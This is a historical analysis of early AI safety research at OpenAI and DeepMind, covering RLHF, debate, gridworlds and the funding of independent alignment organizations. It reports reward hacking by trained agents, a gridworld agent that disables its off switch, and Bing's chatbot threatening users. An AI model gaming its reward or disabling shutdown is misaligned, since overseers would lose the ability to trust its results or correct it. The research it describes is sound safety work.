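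OpenAI was open about its work on AI capabilities. Clark, then its strategy and communications director, told a congressional hearing that much of its research was about pushing the frontiers of the field's capabilities (Clark, 2018). People disagreed about whether this focus mattered.

Amodei thought that his own work might speed up AI a little, but that the effect was probably minor. He was torn about whether slowing AI down would help. He said more time is always better if safety is the only concern, but researchers might be unable to solve some of the hardest safety problems until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case a delay would only postpone the rush. The speed of the whole field was outside his control anyway. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he hoped that friendships and joint research would reduce mistrust between the two labs, though he admitted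 that this would be harder with many labs and with governments. His answer addressed the race Hoffman described, between OpenAI and DeepMind, but did little to address the fear that other developers would join.

Leike thought concerns about working on capabilities research were "overemphasized" and that people early in their careers should concentrate on building skills.

Christiano gave a more careful reply in a 2019 conversation that Bensinger (2019) transcribed in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. He distinguished work that changes when advanced AI arrives from work that changes how well its arrival goes. He thought average AI research brings everything forward, including progress on safety, and has a roughly neutral effect on the long-term future. Doubling the number of people in AI, if half of the total cared deeply about the long term, sounded to him "like a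 good trade", despite the lost time for alignment research. He would have preferred that the extra people think directly about how to make the long term go well, so even on his account, capabilities research was second best for someone who could do alignment research instead.

The claim of neutrality is the weakest part of this argument because it depends on safety speeding up in step with everything else. Some progress, such as working out a difficult theory or getting governments to agree, may take years, and faster AI leaves fewer years for it. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, commented that he would regard a general speed-up as bad news. He also offered, as something to think about rather than as career advice, the principle that each person should first make sure not to destroy the world personally.

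In the same conversation, Wiblin worried that people who took a neutral job to gain skills, planning to switch to safety later, would get stuck and convince themselves that whatever they were doing was useful. Christiano agreed that this was a risk, and the only remedy either man proposed was to remember the original plan. They were discussing people who could not yet get a safety job, but a safety researcher at a lab may also grow more comfortable with the employer's plans over the years.

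Christiano kept connections outside OpenAI. When he spoke to Bergal in 2019, he was a research associate at FHI and a board member of Ought, a nonprofit that worked on related problems. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals, he also offered money to other alignment researchers and said he expected to fund subjects outside the usual research paradigms or people with unusual backgrounds. He evidently thought some useful work would not happen inside the established institutions.

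### Pay, visas, colleagues and the burden of founding

Researchers may have had reasons they did not mention, most obviously money, given what the labs paid. Amodei, Christiano and Leike did not give it as a reason for joining. Amodei said he had no interest in getting rich from AGI, but he reassured listeners that research like his led to secure, well-paid careers. Leike said much the same about a doctorate in machine learning. Few people volunteer in an interview that they took a job for the money, so pay is still a plausible motive, though there is no direct evidence for it.

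There is no evidence that visas played a part either. A foreign researcher may well find it easier to join a large employer abroad than to start an organization there, but this probably made no difference to Leike, a German who could work in London without a visa in 2016. The closest any of the researchers came to mentioning visas was Amodei's remark that it was convenient to have one safety team in Europe and another in the United States.

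Good colleagues are by far the best documented of these personal motives. Amodei named them among his reasons for joining OpenAI. Leike was delighted to sit across from two famous professors at DeepMind and to be able to ask world experts in many fields questions. DeepMind also employed research engineers who helped build and test models, which gave researchers more time to think. The motive was partly professional, since people do better research with good colleagues.

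Guesses about why a researcher changed labs can be wrong. Ian Goodfellow, who studied how attackers can fool neural networks, had left OpenAI to return to Google. One commenter on Hoffman's post took this as a sign that OpenAI cared less about security. Another, who had asked Goodfellow in person, reported that he left because the people he worked with every day were all at Google.

None of the three said that the time running an organization takes away from research had put them off founding one. Amodei mentioned that he had never worked at a startup before OpenAI, that hiring so many people so quickly was hard, and that he was not much involved in hiring except for the safety team. A founder would have had to do all of it, so it is reasonable to guess that the burden deterred people, but Amodei was describing OpenAI's growth, not explaining why he joined.

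There is no record that Amodei, Christiano, Irving, Leike, Olah, Ortega or Ziegler considered founding a nonprofit before joining a lab. Ziegler had an offer from MIRI, but it was for a job at an existing organization. Krakovna had helped to found FLI, but there is no record of whether she considered founding a research group before she chose DeepMind.

The researchers' silence about starting their own organizations is weak evidence of whether they considered it, because interviewers asked about other alternatives. Wiblin asked Leike whether he had considered policy work, and asked Amodei how OpenAI compared with a university. But Amodei said in 2017 that he wanted to stay at OpenAI and do research until AGI arrived, so he probably wasn't planning to start his own organization then.

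Christiano came closest to the subject in 2018, when he discussed whether new money and people should go to existing organizations or new ones. He was wary of new AI developers, because agreements become harder to reach as the number of developers grows. But for projects that worked only on alignment, he thought the choice between joining an existing effort and starting a new one was not a huge deal and should mostly depend on other considerations, which he did not specify.

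## 2017 to 2020: what the safety teams did with a lab's resources

Amodei and Leike both wanted to study safety through experiments and thought a lab was a good place to do it. From 2017 to 2020, the two safety teams ran increasingly large experiments on training AI systems from people's judgements. They also published several proposals for supervising more powerful systems, and this second line of work needed very little computing power. A small nonprofit could have paid for most of the two teams' work. The main exception was the research on language models, which started from models OpenAI had built.

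### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind DeepMind's Atari player, requires someone to define a reward. That is easy for a game with a score but hard for a task like scrambling an egg. A cook can recognize good scrambled eggs without being able to define them in terms of a robot's sensor readings. The cook could watch the robot and score every attempt, but the robot may need thousands of hours of practice.

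Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by training a second neural network to predict people's judgements. Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the second network a reward model. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent (the system in training) acts in a game or a simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to get more reward from the reward model.
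2. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. Another algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices people have made so far.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the totals for two clips. The predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

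*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Suppose a person compares two clips of a simulated robot learning to do a backflip. The reward model gives a total of 2 to the clip where the robot almost lands the flip and a total of 1 to the clip where it falls over. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted probability that the person will prefer the near-landing is 7.39/10.11, or 73 percent. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. The reward model changes slightly if the person prefers the near-landing and more if the person prefers the fall, because it had given the fall a probability of only 27 percent. People make mistakes, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. This lowers the 73 percent to 71 percent and keeps any prediction from going above 95 percent.

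Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In a driving game, the agent did better than one trained on the real score with a similar algorithm, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level. The researchers also taught behaviors that had no existing reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

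People had to keep comparing examples of the agent's behavior while it learned. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes exploited gaps in the reward model, which showed that learned rewards are also open to reward hacking. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies became extremely long.

One Atari run cost about $25 in rented computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage. A thousand runs would have cost $61,000, or about 3.5 percent of MIRI's 2016 budget. Tom Brown, one of the six authors, listed no employer. Other researchers had already been training systems from human ratings or rankings since at least 2011, though on much simpler tasks.

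An outside group would have lacked people who could make deep reinforcement learning work, and perhaps someone with Amodei's sense of what would persuade other researchers. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical. He had considered using a program to simulate the judges, but Amodei, his manager, convinced him that real people would make a stronger case. A nonprofit with two or three good deep learning engineers could have done this project, but it would have had difficulty hiring them in 2017.

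### From games to language models

Christiano wanted to use the method on language models next. He and a colleague, Alec Radford, built a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI around then and in 2018 started a larger team on the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results. The team used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

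The training worked much as it had for games, with a language model as the agent and pieces of text as its actions. But a reward model is reliable only for text fairly similar to what its judges have seen. A language model that pursues the reward without restraint can end up producing nonsense that happens to score well. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score *r* that the reward model gave to a piece of text:

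*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the probability that the original model would write this text, *π* is the probability that the new model would, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a sentence and *β* is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.46. Training can still change what the model writes, but only when the change raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty.

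Retraining the model on about 5,000 human comparisons was enough to make it continue stories more cheerfully or more vividly. In each comparison, a person chose the best of four continuations. People preferred the retrained model's continuations to the original's at least 86 percent of the time.

Summaries were much harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which skipped the greetings at the start of a post and then mostly copied whole sentences. The labelers, hired through the company Scale AI, preferred these summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. This was a warning sign, because copied sentences are nearly always accurate and easy to check, so labelers in a hurry had probably been rewarding copying instead of what the researchers wanted.

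One night a coding error reversed both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, but training now pushed it toward the text that people would rate lowest. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed the problem with the labelers and used much larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the labelers carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

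People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating human summaries. On this task, human feedback improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, but after adjusting for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time. The old weakness also remained. When the researchers trained a model too hard against an early reward model, the summaries got worse, and eventually people liked a summary less the higher its predicted score.

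This project did depend on the lab, and the models it started from were the hardest thing to replace. Colleagues at OpenAI had trained those models, which were of the same type as GPT-3, and the company did not release GPT-3 for others to modify. The cost of training was less of an obstacle. Retraining the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (320 days of work for one graphics processor), which would be $8,000 at the 2017 price of $25 a day. Newer processors cost more and a project needs many runs, but a well-funded nonprofit could have afforded the training. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid labeling, which probably cost more than the final training run.

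Outsiders could still do this kind of research on a smaller scale. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues, who were independent of OpenAI, used human ratings of 2,500 news summaries to learn a reward function, then trained a summarization model with it. People preferred its summaries to those from a model trained to maximize a standard automatic score. An independent group could therefore have shown that the method worked for language, but probably not that it worked this well on models this large.

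RLHF is now a standard step in training chatbots. In some versions, such as the one in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), an AI model makes the comparisons instead of a person.

### Research that needed little computing power

In November 2017, DeepMind's safety team published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of nine test worlds that illustrate eight safety problems. In each world, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent sees a reward but not its performance score, which measures what the designers actually want.

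In one world, the agent has to water tomatoes and gets a reward for each tomato that looks watered. It can also step onto a square with a bucket, which covers its head and makes every tomato look watered. It then gets the maximum reward while the tomatoes dry out. In another, the agent has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50 percent chance of being switched off, but it can take a detour to a button that disables the off switch. The agent gets more reward on average if it presses the button.

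The researchers tested two of the best learning algorithms of the time. Both became good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score wherever the two measures differed, as expected, since neither algorithm was given the hidden score. The worlds were useful mainly because they turned arguments about safety into problems that anyone could run. DeepMind released the code for free, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still included the worlds among the field's benchmarks. The agents' networks had just two layers of 100 units, which an ordinary computer can train, so MIRI, FHI or a university group could easily have afforded the project.

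The safety teams also published three proposals for scalable oversight. All three address a limit of RLHF, which is that people can compare two backflips but may be unable to judge a plan for a country's economy or a long piece of code.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to win debates against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A judge who could not follow the whole subject might still be able to settle the single point on which the debate ended.

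Their example from mathematics shows how this could work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks how many lie in each half of the range. Alice's two answers have to add up to 26, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For numbers up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds. In complexity theory terms, a judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP, but perfect debaters could lead the same judge to correct answers for every problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class.

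The experimental evidence was thin. In one experiment, an honest program and a lying one took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. The researchers also informally tested a version with people, who argued about whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog.

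Researchers have kept working on debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original scheme could require the honest side to do an exponential amount of work, and designed versions that avoid this. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025) set out what researchers would still have to show before a company could rely on the method.

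*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can help the person with harder questions in the next round.

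The experiments used five toy problems. In one, a fixed rule shuffled 64 items, and the system had to predict where an item would be after 32 shuffles. That question can be split into two: where the item is after 16 shuffles, and where another 16 would take it from there. The system learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program, not a person, split the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can split real problems this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged.

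DeepMind's proposal, recursive reward modeling, uses AI assistants to help a person judge the work of the system being trained. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training a system to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so other systems summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People train these assistants with reward models too, since their tasks are easier to judge. The proposal assumes that systems can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues thought reward hacking might be its greatest weakness, and did not know whether small errors by the assistants would grow from one round to the next.

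A small nonprofit could have produced any of these proposals, and one, Ought, was already doing similar work. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as closely related to "factored cognition", a 2018 Ought project in which people divided hard tasks into manageable pieces.

Christiano did RLHF first because the more ambitious methods also learn from expensive judgements, so researchers needed a working basic version to build on. That is a fair argument for having access to large models, but the access helped less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Even OpenAI did not yet have the models that would have made a lab worth joining to work on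 these methods.

### Whether RLHF sped up the race

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Some people in AI safety concluded that the safety team's best-known result had mainly helped turn AI into a popular product. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this argument in reply to Christiano's 2023 essay. He thought that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, which he compared to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

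The researchers knew that their safety work could also make models more capable. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that learning from human judgements was important for both capability and safety, and mentioned dialogue as a particularly relevant use.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT owed its success mostly to a better underlying model, a convenient chat window and the public's failure to notice how good GPT-3 already was. He thought training on well-written example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and he was confident that somebody else would soon have used RLHF. He considered it unwise to delay AI by keeping it less useful, because people would underestimate what it could do and progress would be more sudden later. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

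Habryka was not convinced that others would have done it. He said that by early 2023 the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. A later comment cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened its users and was apparently trained without RLHF. The claim about its training was a guess, but if it was right, example conversations were a poor substitute for RLHF.

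Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought ChatGPT had brought advanced AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of its impact.

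Christiano is probably right that RLHF would have arrived anyway, since Böhm's group was working on the same idea in 2019. But this also weakens his case for the benefits. If others would have developed RLHF a year or two later, the safety team gained only that much time to build on it, and most of the methods it hoped to build needed larger models than it had. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, because researchers could have waited and studied methods that worked on small models.

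He also wrote that critics would have had a stronger case that safety researchers had done harm if they had focused on the researchers' help in training the language models themselves. Amodei and Ziegler, for example, both co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and they could hardly have done that work at a small nonprofit.

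## Independent organizations founded from 2016 to 2020, and whether hiring by labs held them back

Most alignment research before 2021 needed little that only a lab could provide. Yet only two organizations founded outside the labs between 2016 and 2020 worked mainly on technical alignment research: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ought, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

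### The new organizations

An independent organization counts here if it started between 2016 and 2020, employed its own researchers and worked mainly on technical alignment. University centers can qualify. The table lists the two organizations that qualify and four that came close, with starting years from Timelines.

| Organization | Started | Founders | Early funding | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
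| CHAI | 2016 | Stuart Russell and other professors | $5.6 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | Technical alignment research |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2017 | Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher | Jaan Tallinn paid for its grants | Help and grants for other research groups |
| Ought | 2018 | Andreas Stuhlmüller | $525,000 from Open Philanthropy, plus a grant from Christiano | Technical alignment research |
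| Median Group | 2018 | Researchers from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the hedge fund Numerai | Not known | Forecasts of AI progress and other global risks |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 2018 | Stanford faculty | Not known | Safety of automated systems in general |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 2019 | Jason Matheny, at Georgetown University | $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | Policy research |

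The total could rise to three or four under a looser rule that included the Stanford center and perhaps the Median Group. AI Safety Support, which launched in 2020, helped people enter the field but was not a research group. Redwood Research seems to have existed in some form from 2019, but it only began to grow quickly in 2021, so it belongs with the later organizations.

Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, opened CHAI in August 2016. Its researchers studied how a machine could learn what people want while remaining unsure about it. One early result, the off-switch game, shows how this uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let its owner switch it off. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks is equally likely to do its owner 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. The expected benefit is zero whether it acts at once or switches itself off. If it waits and leaves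 the off switch alone, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected benefit is 5 units.

In a paper for MIRI, Ryan Carey objected that this reasoning can fail when the robot's beliefs about human values are badly wrong. The forum author Larks, who reviewed the field for donors every December, agreed with the general point but thought Carey's examples added little. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, written at the end of 2017, Larks praised CHAI's papers but doubted that machines would accept correction this naturally. This kind of work required mathematicians and modest experiments but did not require a lab's computers.

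Stuhlmüller came to Ought from Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. Ought wanted to test whether people can split real problems into easier parts, an assumption that Christiano's iterated amplification experiments had left open. It built a web application for this and used people in place of AI systems. Its first grant from Open Philanthropy, in May 2018, and a contribution from Christiano allowed it to hire up to three people.

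Open Philanthropy gave Ought another $1 million over two years in November 2019. A few months later it added $1,593,333, an amount set by a committee that advised it on such grants. In February 2020 Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in new donations, including these two grants. Almost a quarter of the total, $900,000, came from Christiano, who was then a researcher at a lab. Nisan Stiennon, who worked on OpenAI's summarization project, was one of the smaller donors.

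By the same rule, at least six organizations started from 2021 to 2023: the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood in 2021, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety in 2022, and Apollo Research and METR, which had begun as a team inside ARC, in 2023. That is two a year, five times the rate of the previous five years, when two started in total.

But the field had also grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 300 in 2022, so two new organizations a year is roughly 0.7 for every 100 researchers. Nobody has a good count for the earlier period, but if the field averaged 50 to 100 people, two organizations in five years comes to between 0.4 and 0.8 a year for every 100 researchers, which is about the same rate.

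This calculation is rough. One commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought it missed dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work, and a single extra founding before 2021 would raise the earlier rate by half. The low number of foundings also does not by itself show that anything held people back, because there may have been very few people who could have founded an organization.

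### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's largest early grant for AI safety went to a lab. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work.

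Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It wanted to work closely with an organization that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It concluded, relying largely on its technical advisors, that OpenAI and DeepMind best fit this description. It thought such organizations would be essential for providing good places to do technical safety research, making the subject respectable, and shaping policy if transformative AI seemed close. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

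Open Philanthropy knew that the size of the grant would surprise people. It mainly argued that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any organization working only on reducing risk. It also disliked providing too much of any grantee's income, and OpenAI had other donors. The grant's $10 million a year was nearly as much as OpenAI had spent in all of 2016, but OpenAI was growing so fast that this covered only about a third of its spending in 2017.

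OpenAI emphasized distributing AI broadly when it launched, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, though it expected some in the future.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties make it harder to treat Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI as independent, though they do not show that the grant was a mistake.

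MIRI received much less. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy was not convinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other safety research, had trouble judging the quality of the results, and feared that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement.

Open Philanthropy changed its mind about MIRI in 2017, mostly because of one MIRI paper. "Logical Induction" describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where simple trading programs bet on the statements, and sets them so that no such program can make unlimited profits without risking much. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety reviewed the work very favorably. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $3.75 million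 over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It was still skeptical because of most of the advice it had received, but it now saw a real chance that MIRI's research would be extremely valuable.

OpenAI therefore received eight times as much per year as MIRI. Open Philanthropy preferred to work with labs, but it was also willing to spend a lot on independent research when it liked the people and the plan. Its first grant to CHAI was eleven times the size of its grant to MIRI that year, and in 2018 it granted FHI $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety.

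### What the OpenAI grant changed

People still disagree about the effect of the $30 million grant to OpenAI. OpenAI already existed and had wealthy backers, so it would almost certainly have carried on without the grant. Defenders think it would have raised its next round sooner, or its first donors would have given more. Critics reply that frontier research is unpredictable and each extra experiment is another chance at an impressive result, so the money may have slightly raised OpenAI's chance of success. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have needed to find only another $30 million to keep going, far less than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019.

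Critics also argue that the grant made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people worried about AI to work there. They add that the money could have been used elsewhere. At MIRI's 2017 rate of spending, $30 million would have lasted almost 16 years. Defenders reply that the grant was meant to buy influence over a dangerous technology, and some think the real mistake was losing the board seat later.

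The criticism of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI that matters most for the founding of organizations is that it drew people to OpenAI. The grant cannot explain the most important cases, Amodei and Christiano, because both joined before it was made in March 2017. It may have reassured people who joined later, such as Irving and Ziegler, but neither is known to have mentioned it. There is also no known case in which someone asked for money to start an alignment group and failed to get it because Open Philanthropy had spent it on OpenAI.

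### How smaller donors saw the choice

Larks's reviews give an idea of what donors outside Open Philanthropy thought. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, written in late 2016, compared each organization's research that year with its budget. Larks admitted that this method was unfair to new organizations, whose value lies in the future, but noted that many already had enough money for a few years. Larks also criticized the personal ties involved in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, since analysts and the people they were assessing sometimes shared a house or dated each other's coworkers.

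A year later, Larks's favorite paper was possibly the one on learning from human preferences by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, which came from the labs. But Larks gave most of that year's donation to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small policy-minded group that spent about $117,000 in 2017. Small donors could do little for a lab's safety team, because the lab had plenty of its own money. CHAI was not looking for donations either. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, Larks complained that some of the groups doing the best work were already well funded, while MIRI's work was becoming harder for outsiders to judge.

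Larks thought that a new organization should first get money from people who knew it well, then larger amounts from less expert donors once it had work to show. Ought's funding followed this pattern. Under this pattern, a founder needed the trust of a few well-informed people, some of whom worked at OpenAI. Larks also worried about this concentration of influence, since Nick Beckstead both worked on grants at Open Philanthropy and managed the Long-Term Future Fund, which collected money from smaller donors.

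### Did the labs cause the shortage of founders?

The argument against the labs is that they hired most of the very few people who knew enough about both alignment and machine learning in 2016 to lead a research group, so those people did not start organizations. By this argument, newcomers then had fewer places outside the labs to learn the work, and the next founders took longer to appear.

Senior people were scarce, but it is less clear that the labs hired most of them. At the end of 2016, the labs employed only about a third of the field outside universities, but a much larger share of the people who could lead experiments on neural networks.

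The argument is weakest in assuming that these people would otherwise have founded something. Amodei and Olah could have stayed at Google Brain, and none of the plausible founders is known to have given up plans for an organization to accept a lab's offer.

Hiring by labs could have helped or hurt the training of new researchers. Labs gave people like Ziegler experience that they later used elsewhere. But a researcher at OpenAI mostly trained people whom OpenAI had chosen to hire, while the same researcher at a nonprofit or a university could have trained others. One independent group with three good supervisors might have added noticeably to such a small field by 2020.

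Founders before 2021 came from outside the labs, with Russell and Stuhlmüller coming from universities and Critch from MIRI. Some of the best-known researchers who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 soon founded organizations. Both facts are consistent with hiring by labs being the main obstacle. But a shortage of money or trained people could have produced the same pattern, because the supply of both was growing by the time those researchers left.

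#### Money

If money was the obstacle, some capable researchers with plans should have failed to find funding. There is little sign that this happened to well-connected researchers. CHAI got its grant the month it opened, and Ought got one soon after it started. By the end of 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund had made one fairly small AI safety grant and still had the other 96 percent of its money. Christiano and Amodei could very likely have raised enough for a small nonprofit, given their ties to Open Philanthropy.

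Someone without such connections could have had a much harder time. Even Ought had only about half a year's expenses in reserve at the end of 2018. Funding also grew just as the number of new organizations rose. According to Timelines, Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, increased to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, and the FTX Future Fund launched in 2022. This money, rather than departures from the labs, probably explains some of the growth in foundings after 2020.

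Christiano also paid for research outside any organization. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered about $120,000 for independent work at $10,000 a month, and stressed that the money had nothing to do with his employers. That would have supported one person for a year, which could help somebody try out the field but was not enough to start an institute.

#### Trained people

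A general shortage of trained people would have made hiring difficult for everyone, including the labs. Such a shortage fits the evidence well, since DeepMind could not find enough qualified safety researchers in 2018 and the number of organizations founded per researcher stayed roughly constant.

The situation had reversed by 2023. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo Research, argued that a lot of talent was going unused because existing organizations could not grow fast enough. He acknowledged his obvious interest in that conclusion. The same argument would have been implausible in 2017, when an organization with money still had to find people to hire.

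The shortage of people made hiring by labs a bigger problem for independent organizations, because with so few possible founders, each one a lab hired was a larger loss. But it also means that the labs' hiring mattered mostly because the field was so small, and that the effect should have faded as more people joined.

#### Access to strong models

CHAI and Ought, the two independent groups founded from 2016 to 2020, both avoided work that needed powerful models, as we would expect if founders were waiting for access to them. But before GPT-3 in 2020, even OpenAI had few models strong enough for the most ambitious alignment experiments. Lack of access therefore explains what the groups worked on much better than it explains why there were only two.

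#### Doubts about existing research

Funders' doubts held back MIRI in 2016, but if anything they should have encouraged researchers to found new organizations. Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's particular approach, which made a new group with a different approach more attractive. For example, it gave CHAI a much larger grant that year. An independent organization led by Christiano or Amodei would have offered the kind of machine learning research that the foundation preferred.

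#### Status and the work of running an organization

People may also have preferred research to management. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that research jobs in AI safety often bring higher status, better pay and better access to advisors than founding an organization, so capable people choose to be researchers. If so, even people the labs never hired should rarely have founded organizations. That is roughly what happened, since most researchers at MIRI and FHI did not found one either. But the essay describes a later and much larger field, so it is weaker evidence about 2016.

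The shortage of trained people best explains why so few independent organizations were founded, and the labs probably made that shortage somewhat worse. Christiano is the person most likely to have founded one sooner if he hadn't joined a lab, because he had his own research program, funded other people's projects and had easy access to the largest funder. Amodei and Olah are less likely cases. Without the labs' hiring, perhaps one or two more independent organizations would have been founded before 2021, raising the total from two to three or four.

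### Professors who left universities for industry

Companies have also hired AI professors away from universities, and that comparable case has enough data for statistical analysis. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied what happened to students' startups after these departures. If losing senior people to industry generally leads to fewer new organizations, their data should show it.

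Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn profiles and found 211 AI professors at North American universities who left fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in companies and 62 started their own. Google and DeepMind together hired 22, more than any other employer. Gofman and Jin then identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI startups.

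Their method compares each university with itself over time, after removing changes that affected all universities in the same year. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(1 + *N*) = university effect + year effect + ranking effect + *βD*

Here *N* is the number of that year's graduates who later founded an AI startup. *D* is the yearly share of the university's AI faculty who had tenure (a permanent post) and left, averaged over the six years before the students graduated. Adding 1 to *N* keeps the logarithm defined when a university produced no founders. Gofman and Jin estimated *β* at about −2.6. One standard deviation of *D*, a typical difference in departures, was 0.02, and −2.6 × 0.02 is about −0.05. They therefore concluded that an increase of that size reduced the number of founders by about 5 percent.

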